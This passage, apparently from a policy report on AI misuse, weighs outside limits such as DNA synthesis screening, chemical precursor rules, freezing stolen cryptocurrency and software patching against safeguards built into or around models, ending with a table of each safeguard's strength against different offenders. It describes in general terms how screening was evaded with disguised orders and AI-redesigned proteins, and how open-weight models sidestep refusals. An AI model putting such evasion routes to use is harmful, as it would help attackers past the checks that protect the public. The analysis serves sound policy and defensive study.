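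For now, people who misuse AI models face legal risk mainly from older laws against fraud, hacking, threats and violence, which apply whatever software the offender used. Whether those laws deter anyone depends on the chance of getting caught, which is low for someone using an open-weight model privately until others see the results.

### Biological and chemical supplies

Many companies that make synthetic DNA compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium follow a common screening procedure, and the consortium has estimated that they hold about 80% of the world market. Screening remains voluntary in most places. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen, but a 2025 executive order told officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.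 In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory.

Tests of screening have given mixed results. In an exercise the FBI knew about, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Specialists designed the orders, so the result is better evidence about skilled buyers than about novices. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could also get past screening software. After a fix, the software still missed about 3% of the versions judged most likely to work. It appears that screening can improve if someone looks for its weaknesses before an attacker does.

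Controls on chemicals follow the same principle. The EU restricts the sale of certain explosive precursors to the public and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. The Palm Springs bombing shows that a bomber still needs materials a chatbot can't supply, and that people sometimes manage to get them.

### Stolen money and unpatched software

Criminals who steal money have to turn it into something they can spend. Exchanges can freeze stolen cryptocurrency, and investigators can follow it because most transfers are public. This is a serious problem for novices, who can easily reveal their identity when cashing out, but less so for states. Two months after North Korean hackers robbed Bybit, the exchange's chief executive reported that less than 4% of the stolen money had been frozen and about 28% had become untraceable.

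Ransomware victims can also refuse to pay. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransomware payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Better backups, police action and more refusals may all have contributed to the fall, which happened while AI was making malware easier to write.

Patching removes the flaw an attacker needs, so it works against both novices and professionals once users install the update. But organisations are often slow to do so. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches found that they fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws it tracked in internet-facing devices, and took a median of 32 days. In 2023, attackers who exploited flaws after a patch came out began an average of five days after its release, according to Google's Mandiant. AI has probably shortened that period, as Epoch AI's result with the Firefox fixes suggests.

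AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws, but repairing a flaw everywhere is a very different job from finding it. A software maker has to test the repair, and a hospital may have to take equipment out of use to install it. If AI finds flaws faster, the backlog of repairs will grow unless repair speeds up as well.

### How much weight the outside limits can carry

There is a good case that, for biological attacks and theft, these outside limits now matter more than the safeguards in or around a model. A person can download a model that doesn't refuse, get an agent to do much of the technical work and never open an account with a company that might notice. But a DNA supplier, a cryptocurrency exchange or a patched server presents the same obstacle whichever model they use. Active Site's laboratory trial also suggests the manual work remains hard even for people who have the equipment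 and materials.

The argument doesn't apply to every kind of misuse. Fake nudes require no physical materials and no buyer, so limiting them depends almost entirely on hosting sites, platforms and criminal law. Propaganda needs an audience, and reaching one depends more on editors and social networks than on any supplier.

It also does not make account controls redundant. If an outside check misses 5% of attempts, 100 attempts produce about five successes, and 1,000 produce about fifty. A misuse filter that makes half the would-be offenders give up therefore roughly halves the harm, even if it never stops a determined one. A 5% gap in screening is also far more serious for a mass-casualty attack, where one success is too many, than for credit card fraud.

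The table gives a rough judgement of how each safeguard affects a novice, a skilled person working alone and an organised group with money and time.

| Safeguard | Novice | Skilled individual | Organised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, monitoring and bans | Strong on that service; avoidable with an open-weight model | Moderate; lost accounts and time | Weak; false identities or stolen keys |
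| Misuse filters | Moderate; many may give up | Weak to moderate; mostly delay | Weak to moderate; mostly delay |
| Vetted access | Strong | Moderate; some would qualify | Moderate; needs an approved person |
| Holding back a closed model | Strong until open-weight models catch up | Same | Same, unless it steals the model |
| Screening at fine-tuning services | Moderate to strong | Weak; can rent a card | Weak; can use its own hardware |
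| Hosting-site rules | Moderate; has to find another copy | Weak; can train an adapter | Weak |
| Cloud customer checks | Weak for small jobs | Weak for small jobs | Moderate for the largest models |
| Criminal law | Moderate; many are easy to identify | Depends on being traced | Weak across some borders |
| EU, California and New York rules for developers | Almost never apply | Almost never apply | Apply only at very large scale |
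| DNA screening and controls on materials | Strong where suppliers take part | Moderate | Weak to moderate |
| Tracing and freezing stolen money | Strong | Moderate | Weak for state-backed groups |
| Software patching | Strong once installed | Strong against known flaws | Weak against flaws nobody else has found |
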